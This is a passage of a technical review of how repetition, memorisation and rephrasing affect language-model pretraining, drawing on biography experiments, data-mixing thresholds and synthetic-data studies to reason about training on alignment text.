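One possible explanation, which none of these experiments tests, is that text can tolerate repetition poorly for either of two reasons. It may be redundant, like code with standard headers and boilerplate, so that a single pass already repeats the same phrases and structures many times. Or, like an encyclopaedia, it may be full of names, dates and figures that appear once and don't help a model predict any other document. Mathematics may tolerate repetition better because a modest number of methods underlies many problems, so repeated training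 on those methods helps with new problems.

Alignment documents could have either weakness. Generated stories may be redundant, while accounts of real incidents contain many details that occur nowhere else. Neither entropy nor loss reliably indicates which problem a corpus has, so a small trial should use a sample of the actual documents and measure held-out loss separately for stories and factual accounts.

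## What repeated exposure teaches: recitation, recall and use

A model that has seen a document many times may be able to recite it, recall what it says or use it, and held-out loss does not show which. Suppose an alignment corpus contains the sentence "An AI system that finds an error in its own work should report it." A model recites the sentence if it can complete it from the first few words. It recalls the principle if it can answer a differently worded question about what an AI system should do about its mistakes. It uses the principle if it points out its own mistake in the middle of a programming task, when nobody has mentioned the principle. A model can recite the sentence perfectly and still fail at recall or use.

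### Recitation

Researchers first studied recitation as a problem to fix. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) found that when a 1.5-billion-parameter model generated text without a prompt, over 1% of its tokens belonged to passages copied from its training data. One 61-word sentence occurred 61,036 times in the C4 dataset. Models trained on deduplicated data produced memorised text about ten times less often and predicted held-out text no worse.

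Much of the near-duplicate text came from machine-generated pages that differed only in names, places or dates. Searching for long identical strings can miss such pages, so Lee and colleagues also compared documents by their overlap in short word sequences. That method would probably detect alignment stories written from one template but would miss stories that repeat the same content in completely new words.

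Carlini, Ippolito and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, gave models the beginning of a training passage and checked whether they continued it word for word. The fraction of passages the models recited grew roughly log-linearly with model size, the number of copies in the training data and prompt length. Going from 10 copies to 100 therefore adds about as much recitation as going from 100 to 1,000.

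*Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) confirms the effect of repetition in models with 1 billion parameters. It also finds that larger batches, in which a model processes more text before each update, led to more recitation, mostly of passages the model had seen more than 32 times. The difference between the smallest and largest batches reached about 90 tokens in a 500-token continuation.

Developers can also suppress recitation almost entirely. *Apertus* (2025), a report on open models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, describes training them with Goldfish Loss, which leaves selected tokens out of the loss so that the model never learns an unbroken chain of words. The developers inserted passages from old books into the training data at different frequencies. The models' continuations overlapped with the real text only at the baseline level, no matter how often a passage had appeared.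 A developer who wants a model to memorize a short statement of principles word for word would have to exempt that statement from such a method.

A model can sometimes recite text that it has not seen repeatedly. In *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), researchers took 1,000 sequences that a 1-billion-parameter model had memorised, removed every exact copy from the training data and trained the model again. The retrained model could still complete a significant fraction of the sequences. Standard licence text is a common example of such text. *Position* (2026), which argues for studying models as they train, reviews similar evidence that when a model seems to have memorised a text after one exposure, it is often reconstructing templated text. A developer testing whether a model has memorised an alignment corpus therefore needs a comparison model that never trained on it.

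Recitation can also begin early. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) reports that much of the memorisation in one 1-billion-parameter model happened early in training. *FictionalQA* (2025) fine-tuned models on invented documents mixed with web text. Loss on held-out documents of the same kind fell and then rose. The researchers see the early part of training, well under five passes, as a period when a model can learn facts and style before it has memorised every document.

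### One biography many times, or several versions

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, tested whether a model that has memorised a text can answer questions about it. They invented 100,000 people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, subject of study, employer and place of work. Each person had a six-sentence biography of about 73 tokens, with the facts always in the same order. They trained a model with 124 million parameters on these biographies alone, for about 540 passes.

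The researchers then fine-tuned the model on questions and answers about half of the people and tested it with questions about the other half. The pretraining data had included everyone's biography, and fine-tuning had taught the model the question format. During pretraining, the model had predicted the first token of each fact with over 99% accuracy. Yet it answered only 9.7% of the test questions correctly. Most of the correct answers were birth dates, which came straight after the person's name in the biographies. A model with 682 million parameters, trained for 1,350 passes, also failed.

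Changing the text worked much better than adding passes:

| Biographies of each person | Correct answers about people in the test half |
|---|---|
| One wording, one fixed order | 9.7% |
| Five wordings, facts in a fixed order | 41% |
| One wording, sentences in five different orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, each with its sentences shuffled | 96.6% |

The amount of training stayed the same, so a model with five versions of each biography saw each version only about 108 times. The variation had to be among biographies of the same person. When each person had a single biography and the order of facts differed only between people, accuracy was only 4.4%.

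To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li froze the trained model and fitted simple classifiers to its internal activations at different points in a biography. When the model had trained on only one fixed biography per person, a classifier could predict the employer with about 2% accuracy until just before the employer appeared, where accuracy jumped to nearly 100%. The model had apparently linked the employer to everything before it, including the birth date, university and subject. A question contains only the name, so the model lacked most of the cues it had learned to rely on.

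With five shuffled versions, a classifier could predict all six facts almost perfectly right after the name. Because the other facts came in a different order each time, only the name always preceded the employer and could serve as a consistent clue. The researchers also fitted classifiers to activations produced by the name alone, and the accuracy of these classifiers closely tracked that of the answers. Fine-tuning could bring out facts the model had attached to names, but it could not attach those the model had stored in another way.

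One of two other ways to make single biographies usable was to put questions about half of the people into pretraining itself. The model then correctly answered 86.6% of questions about the other half, although each person still had only one fixed biography. Questions made up 80% of the training tokens, far more than a developer would normally include.

Adding a second group of 100,000 people with five varied biographies each raised accuracy on people with a single biography from 4.4% to 86.8%, although the text about them did not change. Replacing the second group with Wikipedia and books did not have this effect, and the gain was smaller when the two groups' biographies had different formats. For an alignment corpus, this suggests that varying some of the documents could help a model use the others, provided they are similar in form.

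### How many exposures a fact needs

In a later part of the *Physics of Language Models* series, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured how many bits of knowledge a model can store. Identifying one university out of 300 takes about 8 bits, and a whole biography holds about 48, excluding the name. They also counted exposures instead of passes over the corpus. An exposure is any encounter with a fact, in any wording, so a single pass can contain many exposures to the same fact.

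Models stored about 2 bits per parameter with 1,000 exposures to each fact, and about 1 bit with 100 exposures. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a later estimate of about 3.6 bits per parameter for similar models, so the exact capacity is uncertain.

Repeating the same wording hardly reduced the amount stored. Models that saw one version of each biography 1,000 times stored almost 2 bits per parameter, about as much as models that saw 40 rewritten versions 25 times each. Yet the earlier experiments had found knowledge learned from a single version nearly impossible to extract with questions. A model can therefore do well on a measure of stored information, as on a recitation test, without being able to use the knowledge.

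A model's total capacity is unlikely to limit how much of an alignment corpus it can store. If 50 million tokens of alignment text were as dense in facts as these biographies, they would hold about 33 million bits. At 1 bit per parameter, that would take up 0.13% of the capacity of a model with 25 billion parameters.

Competition from other text may matter more. Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on data in which one eighth of the tokens described the people of interest and the rest described 100 million other people, most of whom the model saw at most once. With 100 exposures to each fact about the people of interest, the models stored about a twentieth as much of that knowledge as they did without the competing text. With 300 exposures, they still stored only a third as much as with 100 exposures and no competing text. This is a harsh test, because random biographies consist almost entirely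 of facts to memorise. The competing text did no harm when it instead described the same 1,000 people repeatedly.

A marker at the start of each useful biography reduced the 20-fold loss to twofold. The researchers compare it to putting a website's name at the top of every page, which would help a model recognise sources worth learning from. A developer could mark alignment documents in the same way with almost no extra work. But the experiment measured how many facts the model stored, and a model might associate marked text with the marker instead of with ordinary conversations.

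### A share below which facts are hardly learned

Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, mixed invented biographies with real web text and found that a model could fail to learn the biographies even after thousands of exposures. They tested factual recall by having the model complete sentences such as "Gracie Tessa Howell's birthplace is". The wording and order of the sentences changed each time a biography appeared, so fixed wording did not cause the failure.

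A 70-million-parameter model was trained for 32 billion tokens on a mixture that included biographies of 320,000 people. Its accuracy stayed near zero as the biographies' share of the mixture rose from 10% to 25%, and began to climb steadily only above 30%. For a 410-million-parameter model and 1.28 million people, accuracy was near zero at a share of 30% and reached 80% at a share of 40%. Models of up to 6.9 billion parameters showed similar jumps.

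Training for longer barely helped below the threshold. At a share of 20%, accuracy stayed near zero even when the team extended the smaller model's run to 512 billion tokens, or about 3,000 exposures to each person. Above a share of 40%, halving the share roughly doubled the training needed to reach a given accuracy, as expected if only the number of exposures mattered. At lower shares, the training needed grew exponentially or faster as the share fell.

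Gu and colleagues explain this as competition for capacity. Suppose that a model has capacity M and that its loss on web text is C + A/M^α. Let p be the frequency of each fact within the small source. Using a little more capacity for those facts lowers the average loss at a rate of hp. Using it for web text lowers the loss at a rate of

(1 − h) · αA / M^(α+1)

A model that minimises its total loss will store the facts only when hp is the larger of the two. Because all the biographies are equally frequent, they become worth storing at about the same point, so accuracy jumps instead of rising gradually.

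For small shares, the frequency that a fact needs in the whole mixture is therefore

f_min ∝ 1 / M^(α+1)

Larger models have already captured the more valuable patterns in web text, so they have spare capacity for rarer facts. In a separate test at a 1% share, with 10,000 people who appeared at different frequencies, the team measured how the frequency needed to learn a fact falls as model size grows. The exponent was 1.15, compared with the theoretically predicted 1.28. At the measured value, a model ten times larger can learn facts that appear one fourteenth as often.

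This also explains why throwing documents away can help. If a source contains half as many facts, each one appears twice as often at the same share. The team discarded part of the 1.28 million biographies and trained the 410-million-parameter model on the rest:

| Biographies kept | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 25% | 23.5% |
| 50% | 37.5% |
| 56.25% | 39.8% |
| 62.5% | near zero |

The accuracies seem to count every person, including those whose biographies the team discarded. If so, the model trained on a quarter of the biographies learned almost all of that quarter. Keeping a little more than half of the biographies gave the best total, but keeping slightly more left every fact below the threshold.

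Real Wikipedia biographies showed a similar benefit. When an existing model was trained further on data that was 10% biographies, discarding half of the biographies increased the number of facts learned fourfold. Adding compact entries with only a name, birth date and occupation increased it twentyfold when these entries had 30% as many tokens as the original biographies.

Concentrating repeats on fewer documents slightly worsened general loss in Chai and Xiong's experiments, but it can be necessary when a fact is close to the threshold for recall. A developer may have to accept the slightly higher loss if the model must recall specific facts from the corpus.

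The threshold depends on how often a fact appears per training token, so the thresholds of 30% and 40% do not carry over to a smaller corpus or a larger model. At their thresholds, the 70-million-parameter model saw each biography about once every 110 million tokens, and the 410-million-parameter model about once every 320 million to 430 million. Scaling these figures with an exponent of 1.15 gives an interval of tens of billions of tokens for a 25-billion-parameter model. An alignment corpus of 50 million tokens at a 1% share repeats every 5 billion tokens, so its documents would probably appear much more often than the threshold requires.

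For a 1.6-billion-parameter trial model, the same calculation gives an interval of about 2 billion to 4 billion tokens. If the full 50-million-token corpus made up 1% of its training data, the trial model might learn almost nothing from text that the larger model would learn. Shrinking the corpus to 3.1 million tokens, in line with the smaller model and shorter run, would avoid this problem because each document would recur every 310 million tokens. The estimate is extrapolated from small models and invented biographies. An idea that appears in many alignment documents would also recur far more often than any single document.

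### When memorising demonstrations helps

In fine-tuning, heavy repetition can improve a model's performance even on new problems. For *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) trained existing models on long chains of thought, worked solutions that give the reasoning before the final answer. They fixed the number of training updates at 51,200 and varied the number of different examples. They then tested the models on competition mathematics and graduate-level science problems that were not in the training set.

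| Passes | Different examples | Olmo3-7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 17.2% | 15.0% | 8.4% |
| 8 | 6,400 | 36.5% | 33.4% | 29.1% |
| 32 | 1,600 | 38.8% | 36.2% | 22.9% |
| 128 | 400 | 38.4% | 30.4% | 12.4% |

The numbers in the table are average accuracies on three tests. After 32 passes, all three models correctly predicted every token in a sample of their training examples. Olmo3-7B's loss on held-out worked solutions had risen substantially, but its accuracy on new problems had more than doubled. For the same number of updates, repeating 200 examples also damaged the model's general knowledge less than training once on many examples.

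Kopiczko and colleagues suggest repeating the data until a model has memorised its training examples. That works for Olmo3-7B but allows too many passes for the other models. Qwen3-4B did best after 8 passes, when it predicted 96% of training tokens correctly, and had lost most of its improvement by 128 passes. Performance improved with memorisation up to a point, but the experiment does not show that memorisation caused the improvement.

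Part of the gain came from the model learning to finish its answers. After one pass over 51,200 examples, Olmo3-7B finished only 24% of its answers before running out of space. After 32 passes over fewer examples, it finished about 89%. The correctness of the examples seemed to matter less. In another set of runs, models trained on solutions with wrong final answers did about as well as those trained on solutions with right ones, and sometimes better. These results fit the researchers' suggestion that fine-tuning brings out abilities a model already has instead of teaching it new ones.

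This setting differs from pretraining in several ways. The models had learned language, mathematics and science before fine-tuning. The loss covered only the response, and the training data had no large body of web text taking up model capacity. Each example showed exactly the kind of output the tests required. In the biography experiments, by contrast, the model had to learn new facts from one kind of text and then produce them in another.

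### What this suggests for alignment text

These experiments tested models on copying passages, recalling facts about people and solving problems with known answers. None measured a disposition, so conclusions about alignment text are inferences, and different experiments support different ones.

The biography experiments suggest a risk in repeating fixed documents during pretraining. If a principle always follows the same title and introduction, a model may associate it with those words. It might then recite the principle when a prompt resembles the document but fail to apply it when the prompt doesn't. More passes over the same text would strengthen that association. Presenting the principle in different situations and in a different order could help the model associate it with the circumstances in which it should act on it, much as shuffling the facts in a biography helped models associate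 them with the person's name.

The comparison may be too pessimistic. An invented person appears only in their own biography, while a large model's training data already contains many examples of honesty, promises and mistakes. An alignment document can build on those ideas, so the model may need less variation to apply it. But even perfect recall of a principle would not guarantee good conduct, as Baines and colleagues' charter experiment showed.

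The fine-tuning results suggest the opposite for demonstrations. Repeated examples taught models to finish their answers, and this habit carried over to new problems even as held-out loss rose. A developer who stopped training at the lowest held-out loss might therefore stop before the intended behaviour was reliable. It is unknown whether repeated examples of admitting mistakes or accepting correction would work equally well, especially in pretraining.

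A developer could tell these possibilities apart by testing whether the model can complete a passage that states a principle from the corpus, answer questions about that principle in new words, and act on it in situations that no training document describes. Running the same tests on a model that never saw the corpus would separate the effect of the documents from what the model learned elsewhere.

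## Rephrasing against repeating in general pretraining

In the biography experiments, a model learned far more from five versions of each text than from the same amount of training on one version. Several teams have also compared rewriting with repetition on real documents, using models that also train on plenty of other text. They measured held-out loss, benchmark scores and recall of facts, but not behaviour.

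A fair comparison of rephrasing and repeating fixes the total number of training tokens. One model makes repeated passes over the original documents, and the other trains on rewritten versions for some or all of those passes. Many studies instead compare rewritten text with fresh web text. That helps a developer choose between two large sources, but a developer who has already used all of a source needs to know whether rewriting it works better than repeating it.

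### How developers make new text from old

The simplest method rewrites documents in a fixed set of styles. *Rephrasing the Web* (Maini and colleagues, 2024), an early example, prompts a language model to rewrite web pages in a particular style and adds the output to the training data. Qin and colleagues summarise the result as roughly threefold faster pretraining.

A model asked to rewrite a long document in a single step tends to shorten it. *Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025), a report on a trillion-parameter model, describes a pipeline that instead splits each document into segments, rewrites them in order with the surrounding context, and joins the results. The pipeline uses prompts for different styles and perspectives, and a final check compares the meaning of each rewritten passage with its source.

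*Reformulation for Pretraining Data Augmentation* (Hao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that generates pairs of a genre and an audience to suit each document, then rewrites the document for each pair. For example, it might rewrite a news report about a bridge closure as questions and answers for commuters and as a lecture for engineering students. The team used this method to produce 770 billion tokens.

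Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining*, do without prompts. They first represent every document in the corpus as a vector and pair up documents whose vectors are similar, such as a research paper and a program that implements it. They then take a model already pretrained on the corpus and train it to write the second document of a pair when given the first:

maximise Σ log p(d₂ | d₁)

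A document can have several partners, which encourages varied output. Finally, the team draws documents at random from the corpus and has the model write a new document for each.

The new documents differ from their sources much more than paraphrases do. The model wrote an essay on espresso machines from a forum post about coffee houses in San Diego, and in another sample it turned the same post into a promotional piece comparing the city's cafés with New York's. A new document must share its source's subject but need not preserve its facts.

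### Repetition and rewriting at equal training length

Yang and colleagues ran the most carefully controlled comparison. They trained 3-billion-parameter models from scratch at two scales, with three models at each scale trained on the same number of tokens. The repetition baseline made 20 passes over a fixed set of web documents. For the second model, they replaced some of those passes with synthetic documents, each seen once. The third, the "oracle", had access to far more real text.

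| | 200 billion training tokens | 1 trillion training tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Unique real tokens | 10 billion | 50 billion |
| Synthetic tokens | 75 billion | 125 billion |
| Passes over the real text alongside them | 12.5 | 17.5 |
| Unique tokens for the oracle | 200 billion | 482 billion |
| Average accuracy with repetition | 49.49% | 56.57% |
| Gain from synthetic text | 2.17 points | 0.74 points |
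| Gain of the oracle | 5.09 points | 1.50 points |

Accuracy is the average over seven sets of questions on general knowledge and common sense. Synthetic text recovered 42% of the oracle's gain in accuracy in the shorter runs and 49% in the longer ones. The shorter oracle run had 20 times as much unique text as the baseline. The longer one had less than 10 times as much, because Yang and colleagues ran out of unique documents, so it repeated its text about twice. This is a reasonable substitute for using only unique text, since in a separate test with 400 billion training tokens, two passes over half as much text worked almost as well as one pass over all of it.

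The 49% figure is less reliable than the 42%. In the trillion-token runs, the model with synthetic text beat the oracle on three of the seven question sets, but the oracle had gained half a point or less on those three, so the differences could easily be noise. On the other four sets, synthetic text recovered 39% of the oracle's gain. It also recovered only about a sixth of the oracle's improvement in perplexity on held-out text, compared with about half in the shorter runs.

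In this experiment, synthetic text supplemented repetition rather than replacing it. The model in the longer run still made 17.5 passes over the real documents, and synthetic text replaced only the last 2.5. In the shorter runs, the model with synthetic text was behind the baseline early in training and overtook it once the benefit of more passes had levelled off.

*Kimi K2* includes a smaller test on factual recall. Starting from an early checkpoint of the model, the developers compared different ways of training on knowledge-rich text, then measured accuracy on SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions:

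| Training text | Passes | SimpleQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original wiki text | 10 | 23.76% |
| One rephrased version | 10 | 27.39% |
| Ten rephrased versions | 1 | 28.94% |

Training once on each of ten rephrasings beat ten passes over the original by 5.18 points. A single rephrasing repeated ten times gave 3.63 of those points, or 70% of the gain, and using ten different rephrasings added the other 1.55. So the rewritten text helped even when it was repeated as often as the original. It may have stated facts more clearly, matched the format of the questions better, or included knowledge from the model that wrote it.

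The baseline may also be weak, since *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* found that encyclopaedic text lost value quickly when repeated. The Kimi team reports one result for each method, with no estimate of random variation, and does not name the generator.

Hao and colleagues compared their reformulated corpus with repetition and with upsampling, which gives chosen sources extra passes. They report that, at sizes up to 13 billion parameters, models trained with the reformulated text improved more as model size and data grew.

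### Where repetition wins

Qin and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion for all but small models. They compared models trained for multiple passes over a corpus with models trained once on the corpus plus paraphrases of it. A 1.7-billion-parameter generator rewrote each document in up to 16 versions, as questions, mathematics problems, FAQs or tables. They measured held-out loss on documents like the originals.

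The team fitted its saturating law separately to the two methods. A higher R* means that extra passes or paraphrases can add more. The fitted constants give these values of R* for a corpus with 20 unique tokens per parameter:

| Parameters | R* with repetition | R* with paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| 30 million | 14 | 35 |
| 600 million | 4.0 | 0.7 |

At this ratio, paraphrasing was clearly better than repetition for models below about 50 million parameters and clearly worse for models above about 190 million. Qin and colleagues extrapolate that paraphrasing becomes ineffective at 7 billion parameters and above.

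The extrapolation is hard to reconcile with the gains that Yang and colleagues, Hao and colleagues and the Kimi team found in larger models. The proportion of synthetic text may explain the difference. With 16 versions of each document, paraphrases make up 94% of the training data, and the model sees each original only once. Yang and colleagues used 37.5% synthetic text in the shorter runs and 12.5% in the longer ones, and kept repeating the originals. Qin and colleagues did not test combinations of repetition and paraphrasing, which they name as an open question.

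The choice of outcome measure could also matter, since tables and FAQs teach a model less about predicting ordinary prose. Hao and colleagues warn that standard loss can mislead when comparing such models. But in experiments by Qin and colleagues, models with the same held-out loss did about equally well on benchmarks whether they had trained on repeated or paraphrased text, which is some evidence against this explanation.

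### New wording or a new kind of document

"Rephrasing" can mean changing the words of a document or explaining its content in another form. *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2026) separated the two. The team collected 36 documents (computer science papers, US appellate court opinions and medical case reports) too recent to be in the training data of OLMo-2, a family of open models. GPT-4.1 wrote nine paraphrases of each document. GPT-5-mini wrote what they call auxiliary views of each: a blog post, a textbook chapter and a set of questions and answers.

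The model then continued pretraining for 100 steps, each of which mixed text about the 36 documents with general web text. Every version of the experiment used the same number of tokens about the documents, so models given auxiliary views trained on the originals less often.

In the version closest to real pretraining, the team resumed training the 7-billion-parameter model with its original data, learning-rate schedule and batch size of 1,024 sequences, then tested it with multiple-choice questions. Factual questions came from single sentences in the source documents, while inference questions required conclusions that the documents did not state directly.

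| Text about the documents | Factual questions | Inference questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3% | 41.3% |
| Originals | 37.2% | 42.1% |
| Originals and paraphrases | 37.5% | 41.7% |
| Originals, paraphrases and auxiliary views | 40.3% | 49.2% |
| Auxiliary views only | 42.3% | 50.9% |

Paraphrasing made almost no difference. Auxiliary views gave a clear improvement, even on facts that appear almost word for word in the originals. A model trained only on these explanations never saw the original sentences, but it answered questions about them best. However, it did worst of the four trained models at predicting the exact words that completed a factual statement, so seeing the original text still helped with wording.

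Leaked answers are unlikely to explain the advantage of auxiliary views, because the target phrases appeared less often in them than in the originals or the paraphrases. The advantage grew with model size, with the 1-billion-parameter model gaining little and the 32-billion-parameter model gaining the most.

Paraphrasing did help when batches were small. With 64 sequences per batch, the 7-billion-parameter model improved for about 20 exposures to the originals and then got sharply worse on inference questions. With nine paraphrases, it kept improving for about 40 exposures. At a batch size of 256, the originals alone worked nearly as well as paraphrases. Lee and colleagues suggest that larger batches prevent the same overfitting that paraphrasing does, because they contain more general text at each step. This could explain why their results differ from those of the biography experiments,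 which used small batches and no web text.

If this explanation is right, changing only the wording of a small source in a large pretraining run would do little to prevent overfitting, because the surrounding web text already protects against it. The evidence comes from 100 steps of training on 36 documents and covers knowledge of their contents.

### Which rewrites help, and in what proportion

Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained more than 1,000 models to compare the loss from training on web text and on two kinds of synthetic text. Their baseline was natural web text rather than a repeated corpus. Training on rephrased text alone was no faster than training on web text. A mixture of one third rephrased and two thirds web text reached the same held-out loss 5 to 10 times faster at the larger data budgets. The best proportion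 of rephrased text depended on model size and budget but settled at around 30%.

Models trained only on textbook-style documents, which a model composes rather than rephrases, had notably higher loss in many domains, especially with little data. Models trained on mixtures containing these documents also showed signs of model collapse, the deterioration that training on model-written text can cause. Kang and colleagues saw no such signs with rephrased text.

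This is compatible with the good results from textbook chapters in Lee and colleagues' experiment, where each chapter explained a particular document that the model had to learn about, and general web text surrounded it. Kang and colleagues instead tested textbooks as general pretraining data.

*How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) compared individual prompts for rewriting web text. The researchers trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens, half ordinary web text and half text rewritten by a 1-billion-parameter model, and averaged the scores on 12 benchmarks. Both halves came from a high-quality selection of FineWeb, a large collection of web pages. The main baseline was DCLM, the best of the web collections they tested, so this study also compares rewriting with web text, not with repetition.

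| Training text | Average score |
|---|---|
| FineWeb selection, not rewritten | 11.82 |
| DCLM, not rewritten | 13.77 |
| Textbook-like passages of extracted knowledge | 11.81 |
| Summaries | 13.01 |
| Wikipedia-style paraphrases | 13.14 |
| Continuations of the original | 13.73 |
| Tutorials | 14.30 |
| FAQs | 14.45 |
| Varied questions and answers | 14.58 |
| Tables with a question | 14.83 |
| Mathematics problems | 15.31 |

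Niklaus and colleagues conclude that most rephrasing offers little beyond well-chosen web text, while structured formats do better. But even Wikipedia-style paraphrases scored 1.3 points higher than the web text they were rewritten from. That comparison is more relevant to a developer whose source is fixed, though one with access to DCLM could do better by switching to it than by paraphrasing. Mathematics problems and tables may have done better partly because two of the six benchmark categories cover mathematics and tables.

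A good prompt mattered more than a large generator. With the mathematics prompt, the score was 13.80 for a generator with 270 million parameters, 15.31 for one with 1 billion and 14.76 for one with 27 billion. The pattern was similar when the trained model had 6.2 billion parameters. One complicated prompt, which had the generator plan before rewriting, worked better with a 4-billion-parameter generator than with a 1-billion-parameter one. Kang and colleagues found no consistent benefit from generators larger than about 8 billion parameters.

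The quality of the source made little difference as long as the web text in the other half was good. This probably does not hold for a corpus with a specific message. Clear and useful text on any subject improves scores on general benchmarks, but a rewrite can teach a particular principle only if the source, the prompt or the generator supplies it.

### When a new wording acts as another copy

*Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (Kazdan, Levi and colleagues, 2026) used gradients to measure when semantic duplicates start to act like exact copies. A document's gradient describes how training on it would change each of the model's parameters. If two documents have very similar gradients, training on the second largely repeats the effect of the first.

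The team took 1,000 educational web pages and altered them in ways that preserved their meaning, for instance by translating them into Chinese, French or German, dropping 5% of the words, or capitalising every other letter. In small models, the gradients depended mostly on surface features, so a page and its altered version could have gradients no more alike than those of two unrelated English pages. In more capable models, the gradients of a page and its altered version were consistently more alike than those of unrelated pages. This similarity became easier to detect as training went on, and larger models reached the same level after fewer steps.

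Kazdan and colleagues use a simple formula to describe the consequence. Suppose a model trains on n documents that express K different meanings equally often. Let ρ be the similarity between the gradients of two versions of the same meaning, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The number of documents that provide independent training signal is then

n_eff = n / (1 + ρ(n − 1)/K)

With 1,000 source documents, the formula gives:

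| Gradient similarity (ρ) | 10 versions of each | 100 versions of each | Unlimited versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5,000 | 9,100 | 10,000 |
| 0.5 | 1,700 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 1 (exact copies) | 900 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The limit is K/ρ. Once n is well above it, another version adds almost no independent information. Because ρ rises with model capability, the same paraphrases are less useful to a stronger model. The only way to raise the limit is to add new meanings or make the versions differ in more than their wording.

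To see whether the loss of variety affects training, the team built pools of 100,000 to 100 million web documents and let models draw from them repeatedly. The models had 34 million to 344 million parameters. Small pools hardly affected the smallest models but raised held-out loss more and more as models and training runs grew. The relative increase fitted

ΔL / L ≈ a · C^β · K^(−γ)

where C is the training compute and a, β and γ are fitted constants. A trial with a small model could therefore make a paraphrased corpus look more varied than it will be for the full-size model.

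These runs used exact copies instead of paraphrases, because the models were too small to recognise semantic duplicates. The researchers call this a worst case. They did not measure gradients for the rewriting developers commonly use, where a language model changes the format as well as the words. The formula treats the model as fixed, although the model's gradients change after every update.

Redundancy also does less harm for some purposes than for others. Learning a rare fact takes many updates in a similar direction, so versions that add nothing to general ability can still strengthen recall. This may be why auxiliary views became more useful as models got larger in Lee and colleagues' experiment, although the theory predicts less value from rewording. A textbook chapter and a blog post also connect the same facts to different questions and explanations, so they differ in more than wording.

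Kazdan and colleagues also looked for semantic duplicates in existing corpora. In samples from 192 million educational web pages, they measured how close each document's embedding, a vector that represents its content, was to its nearest neighbour. As the samples grew to about a million documents, neighbours became closer at a predictable rate, but beyond ten million they became closer much faster. In Recycling-the-Web, a fully synthetic corpus of 44 million documents, this acceleration began at about a tenth of that sample size, which suggests that synthetic text runs out of new content sooner.

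A corpus with this weakness can still do well in a short test. Niklaus and colleagues trained on text from the same project, also called REWIRE, and it scored 13.49, close to DCLM's 13.77. Their runs were only 21 billion tokens long, and near-duplicates become more common as a run draws on more of the corpus.

### Compute and errors

Comparisons at equal training tokens don't count the cost of generating the new text. Qin and colleagues exclude it explicitly, and Yang and colleagues match only the tokens used in training. Their method also needs a model pretrained on the real documents before it can produce any synthetic ones, so a developer has to pretrain twice.

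The compute needed for prompted rewriting can be roughly estimated from the number of arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, which is about six for training and two for generation. Generating the text with a 1-billion-parameter model therefore adds about 28% to the compute needed to train a 1.2-billion-parameter model on it once. A 27-billion-parameter generator would use 7.5 times as much compute as that training. If the model being trained has 25 billion parameters, the 1-billion-parameter generator adds only 1.3%. The actual overhead is higher because the generator also has to read the source and generation uses hardware less efficiently than training, but it is still small for large models.

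Errors are a more serious problem. An automated check by Yang and colleagues found factual mistakes in 15.1% of the synthetic documents from their shorter runs and 8.7% of those from their longer ones, compared with 1.8% of real documents. A quarter of the synthetic documents from the shorter runs were not relevant to their source, compared with 7.8% from the longer runs, where the synthesiser had learned from more text.

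Average benchmark scores improved despite these errors. Text that misstates a fact can still teach a model about language and the surrounding subject. Misstating a principle in an alignment corpus would be worse, because the principle is what the developer wants the model to learn.

Prompted rewriting stays closer to its source, but its output also needs checking. *Kimi K2* lists factual accuracy, hallucination and unintended toxicity as unsolved problems. Its developers rephrased each large corpus at most twice, even though ten versions did best in their test.

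A single generator can also give all its documents the same structure and tone. Niklaus and colleagues found that varied output mattered more than consistent formatting. Counting duplicates by shared wording may not reveal this sameness. By that measure, the synthetic documents of Yang and colleagues had a near-duplicate rate of 0.8%, close to the 0.7% for real documents.

### Variety or imported knowledge?

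The model that rewrites a document has usually trained on far more text than the document contains, so it can add background, correct mistakes and explain difficult steps. A model trained on the rewritten document gains some of this extra knowledge, which it could not get from the original however many times it was repeated. Any advantage of rephrasing over repetition may therefore come from distillation rather than from variety.

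Yang and colleagues avoid this confound best, because their synthesiser has the same architecture as the final model and learned from the same documents. Their gains suggest that a fixed corpus contains useful information that a model does not learn from repetition alone. But they measured average performance on general questions, and did not compare their method with prompted rewriting of the same documents.

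To test the generator's influence, Lee and colleagues produced auxiliary views with eleven generator configurations and trained the 7-billion-parameter model on each set. Factual accuracy ranged only from 38.5% to 40.5%, above the 37.7% for paraphrases. Accuracy barely correlated with the generator's size or with its own knowledge of the documents' subjects, and the generator with the least such knowledge produced the most useful views. But accuracy rose with the amount of text the generator wrote (a correlation of 0.68), which supports variety as the cause. The test cannot rule out a contribution from imported knowledge, because it covered only eleven configurations, all of them capable of explaining a document they were given.

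Variation can help even when it adds no information. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) reports on a 150-million-parameter model that made many passes over 75 million tokens of web text. Plain repetition soon stopped helping and then did harm. Replacing random tokens with others worked better than masking them, and training the model to predict text from right to left also limited overfitting. Rearranging passages so that the model had to fill in the middle gave no benefit.

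Some of rewriting's advantage over repeated passes could therefore come from never showing the model exactly the same sequence twice, which takes almost no extra compute. A better experiment would keep the source and the number of training tokens fixed, and compare plain repetition, repetition with random token replacement, rewriting by a model trained only on that source and the surrounding web text, and rewriting by a much stronger model. The differences would show how much of the advantage comes from reducing exact repetition, how much from new explanations, and how much from the generator's own knowledge.

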